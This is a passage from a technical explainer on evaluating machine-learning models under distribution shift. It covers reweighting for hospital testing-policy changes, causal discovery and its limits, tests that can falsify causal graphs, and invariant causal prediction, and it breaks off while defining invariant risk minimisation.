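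The result describes a change of testing policy only if the immutable variables include enough of what doctors take into account. Suppose doctors also respond to how ill a patient looks, which nobody records but which predicts the test result. Then the sick patients who had the test have clearer results, on average, than those whom a broader policy would add. Giving the tested patients more weight would make the broader policy look better than it is. The user can safely add more immutable variables as long as they come before the test order in the causal graph. The test result comes after the order, so it can't be included.

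### Sepsis at two hospitals

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 visits to the emergency department of one hospital (Hospital A), and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. They trained an ordinary random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation. They treated test orders as mutable, and demographics and sepsis as immutable.

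They could check the answer against 96,574 visits to Hospital B, which was in the same network and had similar demographics but ordered a test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at Hospital A. The worst subpopulation in the Hospital A data also had an ordering rate of 23% when its share was 39%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at Hospital B, and the actual figure was well within the 95% confidence interval.

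This is encouraging, but it is only one hospital. The theory predicts only that the model should do no worse at Hospital B than in the worst case, not that the two figures should be equal. Accuracy is also a crude measure for a rare disease. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate at Hospital A and 97.2% accurate at Hospital B, where 2.8% of the patients had sepsis, so some of the drop between the hospitals may have nothing to do with test orders.

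The same data supported three other comparisons:

- **A more robust model.** Subbaswamy and colleagues trained a second random forest on weighted data in which test orders were approximately random with respect to sepsis and demographics. It held up better than the ordinary model as the share fell, and the difference was statistically significant for shares of 10% or less.
- **An existing standard.** The ordinary model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score that doctors already use, at every share. This is a demanding comparison, because the subpopulations were the worst ones for the model and not for qSOFA.
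- **Unsafe conditions.** The smaller the share, the weaker the correlation between sepsis and test orders in the worst subpopulation. The model is therefore likely to do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

### Limiting the change in a mechanism

Thams and colleagues ask the user to write down how the mechanism may change. For a yes-or-no variable such as the order, they work with *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. A new policy adds a number d to the log-odds of a test. Adding 1.39 multiplies the odds by four, which turns a testing rate of 20% into 50% but a rate of 1% into only 3.9%. One reason for using log-odds is that an increase of 30 percentage points would be a far more drastic change from 1% than from 20%. A user can also choose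 an overall testing rate instead of d, because exactly one value of d produces each achievable rate.

The user decides how many such numbers to use for the policy. One number for everybody describes a general increase or decrease in testing. Two numbers, one for the healthy and one for the sick, can also describe doctors becoming more or less selective. The policy can also start to depend on something doctors used to ignore, provided this creates no loop in the graph. For continuous variables, the mechanism has to belong to a broad family of distributions that includes the normal distribution. The user then limits the total size of the change, for example by requiring the squares of the numbers to add up to at most 1.

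Reweighting gives the loss for any one policy within the limit, but searching through all of them for the worst is generally hard. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the change. With a single number d added to everyone's log-odds, the approximation is

new loss ≈ old loss + g·d + ½·h·d².

Here g is the covariance between the loss and the order among patients with the same age and disease status, averaged over all patients. The curvature h is the corresponding covariance between the loss and the squared difference between the order (1 or 0) and its expected value. Both are averages over the original data, so the method needs no importance weights.

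For the healthy patients in the invented hospital, g = 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.04 and h = 0.04 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 0.024.

| Change in log-odds | Testing rate | True error | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.69 | 33% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| 2.77 | 80% | 25% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 29.3% | 60% |

The approximation is very accurate for moderate changes but useless for very large ones. In the last row, it is twice the true error and exceeds the 30% error that would result if every healthy patient had the test. Thams and colleagues prove a limit on how far off it can be, which becomes tighter as the shift gets smaller. The approximation is exact when the model is linear and only an average shifts, as in anchor regression.

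The main advantage of the quadratic approximation is that a computer can quickly find its worst case within such a limit, even when there are many numbers to choose. In the invented hospital example, the testing rates of healthy and sick patients can change separately, as long as the squares of the two changes add up to at most 1. The worst case under the approximation is then a policy that tests 26% of healthy patients and 61% of sick patients. The estimated error for this policy is 20.6%, and the true error is 20.5%. Most of the change is a reduction in testing of sick patients, because a missing test increases the error more for them.

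### Shifting the attributes of faces

Thams and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from pictures of faces. They chose this task because it features in research on bias, and do not endorse the task itself. They needed to know the true effect of each shift, so they used artificial data. They sampled attributes such as age group, baldness and lipstick from a causal graph they had specified, then used an image generator trained on celebrity photographs to produce a face with those attributes.

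The classifier was 91.2% accurate. The mechanisms of all the attributes except gender could shift. The shift was described by 31 numbers whose squares could add up to at most 4, which limited its size to 2. A shift of that size, spread evenly, would raise or lower the odds in each case by a factor of about 1.4.

Across 100 validation sets of 1,000 images each, the worst shifts that the approximation found reduced accuracy to 87.4% on average. A direct search using importance weights reduced it only to 88.9%. The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96% of cases and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for the direct search. In one typical example, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. This shift was more harmful than any of 400 random shifts of the same size, which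 suggests that the classifier relied on such associations.

The direct search also badly underestimated the accuracy under the shifts it found, giving 82.1% when the true figure was 88.9%. Thams and colleagues suggest that it overfitted, picking shifts for which the estimate happened to be too low in that sample. The problem became much worse for larger shifts.

| Size of shift | Worst shift by approximation: true accuracy | Estimated by approximation | Estimated by reweighting | Worst shift by direct search: true accuracy | Estimated by reweighting |
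|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

The most reliable procedure was to find a shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by reweighting. The estimates were within about 2.5 percentage points of the truth at every size. Reweighting works well for a shift chosen beforehand, but much less well if the same weights are also used to choose the shift.

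The method would be harder to apply to real photographs, because the experimenters knew every attribute and its parents only from having written the graph themselves. It also covers only changes in how often attributes occur together, not changes in how a face with given attributes looks, such as those caused by a new camera.

### Ruling out absurd policies

Thams and colleagues criticise the use of population shares because a reasonable-looking share can imply an absurd policy. They simulated a hospital in which half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. For any share below 27%, in the worst subpopulation every healthy patient is tested and no sick patient is. The same happens in the invented hospital above at a share of 20%. No hospital would test patients this way, so the resulting error of 45% is not much use as a warning.

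The criticism also applies to part of the sepsis results. With a share of 10%, a record can count up to ten times, which is nearly enough to raise the test-ordering rate from 11% to 100%. The robust model's advantage was statistically significant only for shares of 10% or less.

Thams and colleagues propose going back and forth with experts instead. The tester finds the worst policy within some limits and shows it to doctors, who say whether it could happen. If not, the tester tightens the limits and tries again. In their simulated hospital, the model is 75% accurate before any shift, and the process might go as follows:

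1. With no limits, the worst accuracy is 16%, but this is the absurd policy again.
2. The tester limits how far the change for sick patients can differ from the change for healthy ones. The worst accuracy is now 50%, under a policy of testing nobody.
3. The tester allows only a general change in testing, with a drop of at most 20 percentage points in the overall rate. The worst accuracy is 69%.

The last figure is much more useful, but only if the doctors are right about what could happen. A population share, however, doesn't require anyone to specify the form of the change in advance, and its results are less misleading if the tester reports the testing pattern along with the error, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did. Thams and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

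### A model that ignores the test

A developer could avoid the problem by predicting the disease from age alone, without the order or the result. Testing policies don't change patients' ages or diseases, so this model's error would be the same in every hospital. Thams and colleagues point out that such a model can be overly conservative when shifts are limited, as causal predictors were in the thermometer example.

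Suppose that in the invented hospital a model using only age is wrong about 30% of patients, and the full model is initially wrong about 15%. If doctors instead test half of the healthy and half of the sick, a test order is no longer evidence of whether a patient is sick. The full model's error rises to 26.3%, which is still better than the age-only model's. The two models are equally accurate if doctors test 60% of the healthy and 40% of the sick. If nobody is tested, the full model's error is 32.5% and the age-only model is slightly better. A developer who can rule out policies that make the age-only model more accurate should use the full model.

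In their paper on the pneumonia model, Subbaswamy and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. They trained one model on all the weather measurements and another on only humidity and wind speed, which a statistical method had identified as having a stable relation to rentals. They trained both models on one season at a time and tested them on the other three. The model with all the measurements had the lower average squared error, 51 against 58, but its errors varied over a range of 105, compared with 35 for the other model.

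### When the factorisation is not causal

The formulas for the weights and the worst case do not require the factors to be causal mechanisms. The probability of a patient record can be split up in many ways, and all of them are mathematically correct. For example, a tester who does not know that age influences testing might write it as

P(Y) × P(O | Y) × P(L, A | O, Y)

and change only the middle factor. Thams and colleagues use this factorisation to show that their method still gives an estimate, and even a worst case, for a shift that no change of testing policy would produce.

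Suppose that half of the healthy patients are old and half are young, and that doctors test 30% of the old and 10% of the young. The overall rate is 20%, as before. An evaluator who ignores age and wants to raise the rate to 50% will again give tested patients a weight of 2.5 and untested patients a weight of 0.625. The average weight is then 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 0.625 = 1.19 for old patients and 0.81 for young ones. After weighting, 59% of the healthy patients are old, even though ordering more tests would not change anyone's age.

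This happens because the calculation keeps the last factor, which includes the distribution of age given the order and the disease. The healthy patients with a test therefore remain mostly old, however many of them there are, whereas a hospital that tested more people would have to test more young patients. The estimated error is correct for the weighted population and can show that the model is sensitive to the association between orders and disease. But it does not predict the error at a hospital with a different testing policy, since no such policy changes how old the patients are.

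Weights based on both age and disease average 1 in each age group, so the age distribution stays the same. A tester can check the weights by comparing the patients before and after weighting on every variable that the new policy could not affect. If any of these variables has shifted by more than chance would explain, the weights do not describe the intended change. Passing the check does not prove that the factorisation is causal, because the weights may omit a variable that nobody recorded.

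## Why the causal graph is seldom known

The tests described so far require knowing which way the causal arrows point, at least around the mechanism that changes. A wrong arrow can invalidate a test even with only two variables.

Suppose X and Y are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8. The best prediction of Y is 0.8X, with a mean squared error of 0.36. Two causal models generate exactly these data:

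- X causes Y: Y = 0.8X + noise of variance 0.36.
- Y causes X: X = 0.8Y + noise of variance 0.36.

Now someone sets X at random, with a variance of 4. If X causes Y, then Y changes along with X, and the error stays at 0.36. If Y causes X, then Y does not change, and the error rises to 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 3.56. Always predicting zero would give a lower error of 1.

A tester who has only old records must decide which model is right before simulating this change. Overwriting X with random values and keeping the recorded Y gives an error of 3.56, which is correct if Y causes X. If X causes Y, the edited records pair new causes with old outcomes, and the tester rejects a rule that would have stayed accurate. A tester who wrongly assumes that X causes Y makes the opposite mistake and approves a rule that will fail.

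### Graphs that fit the same data

More records of the same kind would not determine the causal direction, because both models produce the same distribution. *Causal discovery*, which means inferring a causal graph from data, therefore requires more variables or more assumptions.

With more variables, an algorithm can look for *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither helps to predict the other. In the thermometer example, altitude says nothing more about the reading once the temperature is known. But three graphs imply this:

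- altitude → temperature → reading
- altitude ← temperature ← reading
- altitude ← temperature → reading

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. The graphs altitude → temperature → reading, altitude ← temperature ← reading, and altitude ← temperature → reading are equivalent, but the temperature's parent is the altitude in the first and the reading in the second, and it has no parent in the third. A tester therefore cannot work out from the independences alone what has to stay fixed. The independences do rule out altitude → temperature ← reading, in which altitude and reading are unrelated until one knows the temperature. For a chain of 50 variables, there are 50 equivalent graphs, because any of the variables could be the source from which all the arrows lead away.

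Assumptions about the noise can make it possible to tell which variable is the cause. If X causes Y, the relation is linear, and X and the noise are both uniformly distributed, then the largest possible Y occurs only with the largest X, while a middling Y is compatible with many values of X. The spread of X therefore depends on Y, but the spread of Y is the same for every X, and this difference reveals the direction. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) tests DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm based on this idea, on simulated data. The algorithm's accuracy dropped as the noise approached a Gaussian distribution, where the difference disappears.

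Experiments are a more dependable way to choose among equivalent graphs. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, explain that intervening on more variables tends to leave fewer equivalent graphs. Under certain assumptions, intervening on every variable in turn leaves only one. However, someone who can do that can usually run the shifted test directly.

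The number of candidate graphs is a separate problem. Three variables form three pairs, each of which can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction. That makes 27 combinations, and removing the two loops leaves 25 graphs, which fall into 11 Markov equivalence classes. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a computer checking a million per second would need over 130,000 years. Kugler and colleagues put the limit of more efficient exact methods at about 30 variables. Faster algorithms improve a graph step by step, but can get stuck on one that no single step improves, even when a better graph exists.

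### Effects that cancel out

Most discovery algorithms assume *faithfulness*, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it and never because two effects happen to cancel. An example adapted from Kugler and colleagues shows how this can fail. Let all the noise be Gaussian with variance 1:

- Severity of illness = noise.
- Dose = severity + noise.
- Symptoms = 2 × severity − dose + noise.

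Among equally ill patients, each extra unit of the drug reduces symptoms by one unit. But sicker patients get higher doses, and their greater severity worsens symptoms by exactly as much as the extra drug reduces them, so dose and symptoms are independent in the data. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that the graph is dose → severity ← symptoms. In that graph symptoms have no parents, although they really have two, dose and severity. A tester who believed this graph would not expect a new dosing policy to affect symptoms.

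The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random from a continuous range. But near-cancellation can still mislead an algorithm with limited data. If each unit of the drug reduces symptoms by 0.95 instead of 1, the correlation between dose and symptoms is about 0.04, and detecting it with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 4,700 patients. Kugler and colleagues cite earlier proofs that near-cancellation becomes much more common as linear Gaussian models gain variables and arrows, and that under faithfulness alone no method can guarantee a given accuracy at a sample size fixed in advance. Coefficients are also not always random, since a doctor who adjusts each dose until the symptoms look normal produces the cancellation on purpose.

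### Testing for independence

Even without cancellation, an algorithm has to judge from a sample which variables are independent. A test can miss a dependence that exists, and conditioning on other variables makes this more likely. For example, conditioning on eight yes-or-no variables divides 5,000 records into 256 groups averaging about 20 records each, and the test has to look for a relation within those groups.

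Testing conditional independence requires stronger assumptions when the variables are continuous, because hardly any two records share the same value of the conditioning variable. A common choice is *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains after linear regression on the other variables. It can miss curved relations. For example, if X is symmetric around zero and Y = X² + noise, X and Y are uncorrelated. Kugler and colleagues give examples of conditionally independent variables with nonzero partial correlation, and of dependent variables with zero partial correlation.

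Errors also accumulate across tests. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and testing each pair for independence given every subset of the other eight takes 11,520 tests. If all the variables were unrelated, about 576 of these tests would still indicate a dependence at the 5% level. Practical algorithms run far fewer tests, but the early results determine which tests come next, so an early mistake can lead to others.

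### Unmeasured causes and unsuitable variables

Many algorithms also assume that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. In the two-variable example, suppose X and Y do not affect each other, but each equals 0.894 times a hidden variable of variance 1, plus separate noise of variance 0.2. Their correlation is again 0.8, and setting X at random again raises the error of the rule 0.8X to 3.56. Knowing that X comes before Y would rule out an arrow from Y to X, but not a hidden common cause. Some algorithms allow for hidden causes, but they usually leave more arrows undecided.

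All these methods take the variables as given, which is a problem when the data are raw pixels, as in the cow and camel example. The words of a review are not much better as variables, because the effect of "great" on the review's meaning depends on whether "not" comes before it.

A developer can first extract features from the pixels or words, but how to do so depends on the graph. Behnam and Wang (2026) show in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different graphs require incompatible conditions on the features. If the label causes the input, examples with the same label should have the same distribution of features in every environment. If the input causes the label, examples with the same features should have the same distribution of labels in every environment. Imposing the first condition when the second is correct can remove the information the causes carry about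 the label. Their method therefore tries three conditions and favours the one the features can satisfy while still predicting the label well. It recovered the right structure on simulated data, but it assumes that one of three simple graphs is correct and that the data come from several environments.

### How researchers score a discovered graph

Researchers who know the true graph can count an algorithm's mistakes. *Precision* is the share of the algorithm's arrows that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true arrows that it found. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean and ranges from 0 to 1. The *structural Hamming distance* is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the algorithm's graph into the true graph.

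None of these measures shows whether the algorithm found the parents of a particular outcome. Suppose the true graph is altitude → temperature → reading.

| Proposed graph | F1 | Hamming distance | Parents of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| altitude → temperature ← reading | 0.50 | 1 | Wrong |
| altitude → temperature, and nothing else | 0.67 | 1 | Right |
| The true graph plus altitude → reading | 0.80 | 1 | Right |

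All three proposals differ from the true graph by one arrow, but only the first would lead a tester to treat the thermometer as a cause of the temperature. Kugler and colleagues also count the pairs of variables for which a proposed graph would lead to a wrong method of estimating a causal effect. They point out that the choice of measure can affect which algorithm looks better.

The true graph is rarely known for real systems. *Reinterpreting causal discovery as the task of predicting unobserved joint statistics* (Janzing, Faller and Vankadara, 2023) notes that the experiments needed to determine it are often infeasible or unethical, and that sometimes it is not clear what the experiment would be. For example, it is unclear exactly what it would mean to intervene on a person's age or a country's gross domestic product. A systematic review, *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024),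 found that causal discovery research still relies on simulated data and a narrow range of real data sets.

One of the most popular real data sets comes from a 2005 study of protein signalling by Sachs and co-authors. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), its accepted graph has 11 variables and 17 arrows, and unlike most standard benchmarks, the data set includes experimental interventions, which help to check the arrows' directions. More recently, the Causal Chambers project built laboratory devices whose graphs are known from how they were built. One is the light tunnel on which Goddard and Xiang tested their method. As *FoundCause* (2026) describes it, the tunnel has an adjustable light source, rotating polarisers and light sensors, and the known physics of these parts determines the arrows. The tunnel is the closest thing to a real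 system with a known graph, but its parts are much better understood than hospital admissions.

### Results on simulated and real systems

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real data sets. Of the simulated systems, 1,000 had randomly generated graphs and equations, 100 imitated processes such as healthcare delivery, and 100 used scientific formulas. The methods included seven models pretrained on large collections of example systems, and a control that put the variables in random order and used regression to choose the arrows.

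The table shows F1 scores for some of the methods when they had no data from interventions.

| Method | Random systems | Imitated processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| GIES (searches for the best-scoring graph) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| CDFM (pretrained) | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
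| PC (tests for independence) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

FoundCause had the best score on all three kinds of simulated system, but on real data it did about as well as the random control, and eight of the 17 methods scored below the control. With only 13 data sets and large differences between them, small gaps in score mean little, but the scores are low overall. Only about a third of the arrows were correct for CDFM, which had the best average on real data.

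Seven of the real data sets also include interventions: the protein data, two from the Causal Chambers, and four from PetShop, a collection of performance measurements from an online application. Using these interventions, TabCausal averaged 0.46, compared with 0.29 for GIES. About half of TabCausal's arrows were correct, and it found slightly less than half of the published arrows. This is much better than guessing, but a tester who needs the parents of one outcome could easily get them wrong.

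Collecting more data of the same kind would probably not help much. On simulated systems with 30 variables, FoundCause's score rose from 0.43 with 100 records to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000. Some of the apparent errors on real data may be mistakes in the published graphs used for scoring, which Li and colleagues warn nobody has independently verified.

### How simulated data flattered earlier methods

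Simulated data can also reveal the causal order unintentionally. In the three-variable model with s = 10, the altitude has a variance of 10, the temperature 20 and the reading 21. Each variable has the variation of its cause plus some of its own, so sorting the variables by variance recovers the causal order. This isn't guaranteed to work on real data, where the variances depend on the units. Recording the thermometer reading in tens of degrees would reduce its variance to 0.21 and put it first, although the reading still wouldn't cause the temperature.

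Researchers call this pattern *varsortability*. A 2021 study found that it was strong in commonly used simulations and that NOTEARS, an influential algorithm from 2018, implicitly relied on it. Kugler and colleagues note that this could explain why NOTEARS recovered whole graphs when the theory behind it guaranteed only an equivalence class. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, NOTEARS scored an F1 of 0.28 on the randomly generated systems, the same as the random control, though it made fewer total errors because it drew far fewer false arrows.

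The shape of the simulated graphs can also mislead. Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM with FLOP, which finds only the equivalence class and then picks a member at random. On random graphs of 50 variables, FLOP made fewer errors, even though the simulation satisfied all of DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. Such graphs usually have few equivalents, so picking one at random adds few errors. On chains of 50 variables, FLOP found which variables were connected but guessed the directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. A developer who tried only the random graphs would have picked the wrong algorithm for a chain-shaped system.

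Kugler and colleagues found that rescaling the variables to hide the causal order also pushes the models closer to cancellation, which disadvantages other algorithms. They suspect that no simulation can be neutral, and recommend changing a simulation's assumptions step by step to find where each method fails.

### Graphs from experts and language models

People who know a system can rule out many arrows without an algorithm. The order of events is especially useful, and Kugler and colleagues argue that it is often available, for example in studies that follow people over time. Knowing the order of ten variables reduces the number of possible graphs from about 4 × 10¹⁸ to 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, and no two of the remaining graphs are Markov equivalent. This order must be the order of the events, which can differ from the order of the records. For example, a hospital usually records a diagnosis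 after the laboratory result, although the disease came first.

Complete expert graphs are less reliable. People often draw one for an online application by reversing the arrows in the map of which service calls which, because a slow database delays the pages that depend on it. But the map leaves out other influences, such as two services competing for the same processor. The PetShop data include such a map, and it did badly in a test described below.

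Language models can also propose a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables. *CauScientist* (2026) compares its own method with graphs that two Qwen3 models proposed this way for four published networks of 5 to 37 variables. Two of the networks are Asia (1988), about lung disease, and Alarm (1989), about intensive-care monitoring. Both have been public for decades, so a model may have seen the correct graph during training. A good score on them would therefore be weak evidence that the model can propose the correct graph for an unfamiliar hospital.

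Li and colleagues used language models and human reviewers to write some of their simulated systems. For 20 of these, the average quality score rose from 3.80 for versions written from the initial idea alone to 4.48 after adding reference material, planning and a review that removed unsupported arrows. But a language model gave the scores, so they measure how plausible the graphs look, not how often their arrows match a real system. Plausibility is a particularly poor guide when two different graphs both seem plausible, as in the example of the storks and the babies.

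### Tests that can reject a graph

A tester can check some of a causal graph's consequences, whoever proposed it. The most obvious check is to run a discovery algorithm and reject the graph if the result is not Markov equivalent to it. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) tried this in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, using the GRaSP algorithm on simulated systems of 20 variables. The check rejected almost every graph, including the true one, whereas a useful test must rarely reject a correct graph.

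They propose using rare disturbances, such as a failure in one part of a system, and base their tests on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a disturbance raises X to 4 in the two-variable example, and Y reaches 3.2. If X causes Y, this is unremarkable, since 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If Y causes X, the disturbance to X should not have affected Y, and the probability that Y would be at least 3.2 from its average is about 0.0014. The tester can therefore reject the graph Y → X using this one event and normal data showing how X and Y usually vary, which no amount of normal data would allow on its own.

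The tester doesn't need to know where the disturbance began, as long as it began at only one variable. If Y causes X and the disturbance began at Y, then X should be about 0.8 × 3.2 = 2.56, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A value of 4 or more has a probability of about 0.008. The observed values are improbable under Y → X whether the disturbance began at X or at Y, so the tester can still reject Y → X.

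In larger graphs, the tests combine such probabilities across all the variables except those where the disturbance began. Orchard and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the tests reject a true graph no more often than the chosen significance level. In their simulations, the tests rejected graphs less often when more of the graph was correct.

On the PetShop data, the tests often rejected the service map, and during high traffic they did so for almost every disturbance. On the light measurements from the Causal Chambers, they rejected the known graph no more often than expected by chance. Both results are what one would hope for. But the versions used on these data assume that the true graph has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring arrow direction. Some of the PetShop rejections could be due to a violation of this assumption rather than a wrong arrow.

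An older test gave a different result on PetShop. It checks whether a graph matches the independences in the data better than random rearrangements of the graph do, and the service map passed. Both results can be correct, because a graph can be much better than random and still be wrong. Four of the seven real data sets with interventions in Li and colleagues' benchmark come from PetShop. If the benchmark scores methods against the service map, as seems likely, some methods may have received lower scores for correct answers.

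### Why surviving a test is not confirmation

A wrong graph can pass because the test can't detect its particular mistake. Suppose X causes Y, and a disturbance raises Y to 4 while X stays at its average of 0. A tester who believes that Y causes X would expect X to be about 3.2. But outlier tests mainly flag extreme values, and if the tester measures extremeness by distance from the average, an X of 0 is not extreme, so the wrong graph passes.

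Orchard and colleagues say their tests are good at finding two kinds of mistake in a causal graph. In the first, the graph shows a variable affected by the disturbance as having no parents, or only parents that the disturbance did not affect. In the second, it shows such a variable's own effects as its parents. The tests are likely to miss a wrong arrow in a part of the system that the disturbance never reached.

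Tests based on independences have a more basic limit, since they cannot distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. Some predictions about variables that nobody has measured together have the same limit, although Janzing and colleagues propose such predictions as a practical way to judge a graph. Suppose one data set contains altitude and temperature, with a correlation of 0.71, and another contains temperature and thermometer readings, with a correlation of 0.98. The chain from altitude to temperature to reading implies a correlation of about 0.7 between altitude and reading, which a third data set could confirm. But the reversed chain and the graph in which temperature causes both imply the same correlation. Janzing and colleagues accept this because they value a graph for making correct predictions, not for being the true one. However, a tester who wants to predict what happens when the thermometer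 breaks needs to know which way the arrows point.

Passing a test is stronger evidence for a causal graph when the test had a good chance of catching the error that matters. Before relying on the arrow from X to Y, a tester can simulate data in which the arrow points the other way and see how often the test rejects the original graph. If it seldom does, passing is weak evidence for the arrow's direction.

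### How much of the graph a test needs

A tester rarely needs the whole graph. With ten variables, there are 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs but only 512 possible sets of parents for the outcome Y. Besides the parents of Y, the tester has to understand the mechanism that the test will change. How much they need to understand about it depends on how the test changes it.

A tester who can change X in the real world and record the new outcomes does not need to know whether X causes Y or Y causes X. If the intervention is valid, the experiment will show whether the error is 0.36 or 3.56. Editing X in old records and keeping the old outcomes also requires knowing that no path of arrows leads from X to Y. Reweighting old records, as in the hospital example, requires knowing the parents of the mechanism that changes. It is better to find these parents by asking the doctors what they consider when they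 order a laboratory test than by running a discovery algorithm on the records.

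## Using several environments in place of a graph

A tester without a causal graph may still have data from several environments, such as records from different hospitals. If the environments result from interventions on variables other than Y, the relation between Y and its parents is the same in all of them, while other relations may differ. The tester may therefore be able to look for relations that stay the same instead of drawing the arrows. Arjovsky and colleagues add that some stable relations are hard to draw as arrows. The ideal gas law links pressure, volume and temperature in every experiment, but it is not clear which is the cause.

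### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a method called *invariant causal prediction* (ICP). For linear relations, it has three steps:

1. List every subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test whether a regression of Y on those inputs has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (prediction errors) in every environment. Reject the subset if the test finds a difference at a chosen significance level α, such as 5%.
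3. Return only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

Several subsets can pass, and the data do not show which of them is the set of parents. But if the parents' relation with Y is unchanged, their subset passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, any input common to all the accepted subsets must be a parent. Peters and colleagues therefore guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only parents. The guarantee needs neither faithfulness nor a correction for the number of subsets, because only the test of the true subset has to be correct. However, it does not rule out missed parents, and an empty output always satisfies it.

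ICP often returns an empty set. In the three-variable model, altitude (X1) causes temperature (Y), and temperature causes the thermometer reading (X2). The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in both environments. In the first environment, X1 has a variance of 10 and the thermometer's noise has a variance of 1. The table shows what ICP would return, given plenty of data, for several versions of the second environment.

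| What differs in the second environment | Subsets that pass | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | Nothing |
| Thermometer's noise has variance 5 | Empty set; X1 | Nothing |
| X1 has variance 20 | X1; X1 and X2 | X1 |
| Both of these changes | X1 | X1 |

If the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, the empty set passes and the output is empty. For example, a less reliable thermometer shows that the reading's relation with temperature is unstable, but not that altitude is a cause. The output is also empty if two accepted subsets share no input. If the data include both altitude and air pressure, for instance, each might pass on its own because the two are almost interchangeable. In simulations, Arjovsky and colleagues found that ICP rejected most inputs as direct causes and therefore made large errors in the weights of the true causes.

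Each additional environment can rule out more subsets, but each additional input doubles the number of subsets to test, so p inputs give 2^p subsets. At a thousand tests per second, testing every subset would take 12 days for 30 inputs and more than 35,000 years for 50. A smarter search can help in particular cases but probably not in general. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* proves that, even for linear relations and two environments, deciding whether any nontrivial invariant solution exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

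### When the noise in the outcome changes

ICP uses the strict definition of a valid intervention, which requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment. The original two environments of the three-variable model, with s = 10 and s = 20, violate this requirement.

| Inputs used | Weights, s = 10 | Weights, s = 20 | Residual variance, s = 10 | Residual variance, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
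| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

The slope on X1 stays at 1, while the weights in the other regressions change. But ICP also compares the residuals, and the variance of the residuals from the regression on X1 doubles, so ICP rejects the true parent. With unlimited data it rejects every subset, so the user can at least tell that an assumption has failed.

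Smaller samples can produce a wrong answer without warning. With 100 records from each environment, a test for equal residual variances would reject X1 about 93% of the time, but a test for equal slopes would reject X2 only about 14% of the time. The method would then usually output X2, wrongly implying that the thermometer causes the temperature.

Two other common approaches fail here. One is to minimise the largest error among the training environments instead of the average. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors. Minimising any such average for these two environments gives the thermometer a weight between 0.91 and 0.95. The other is to look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. That would exclude altitude, whose variance changes from 10 to 20.

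### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) to allow for changes in the noise and for inputs such as pixels. IRM splits a predictor into a *representation* Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final rule w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments,

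subject to w being the best possible rule for Φ in each environment separately.

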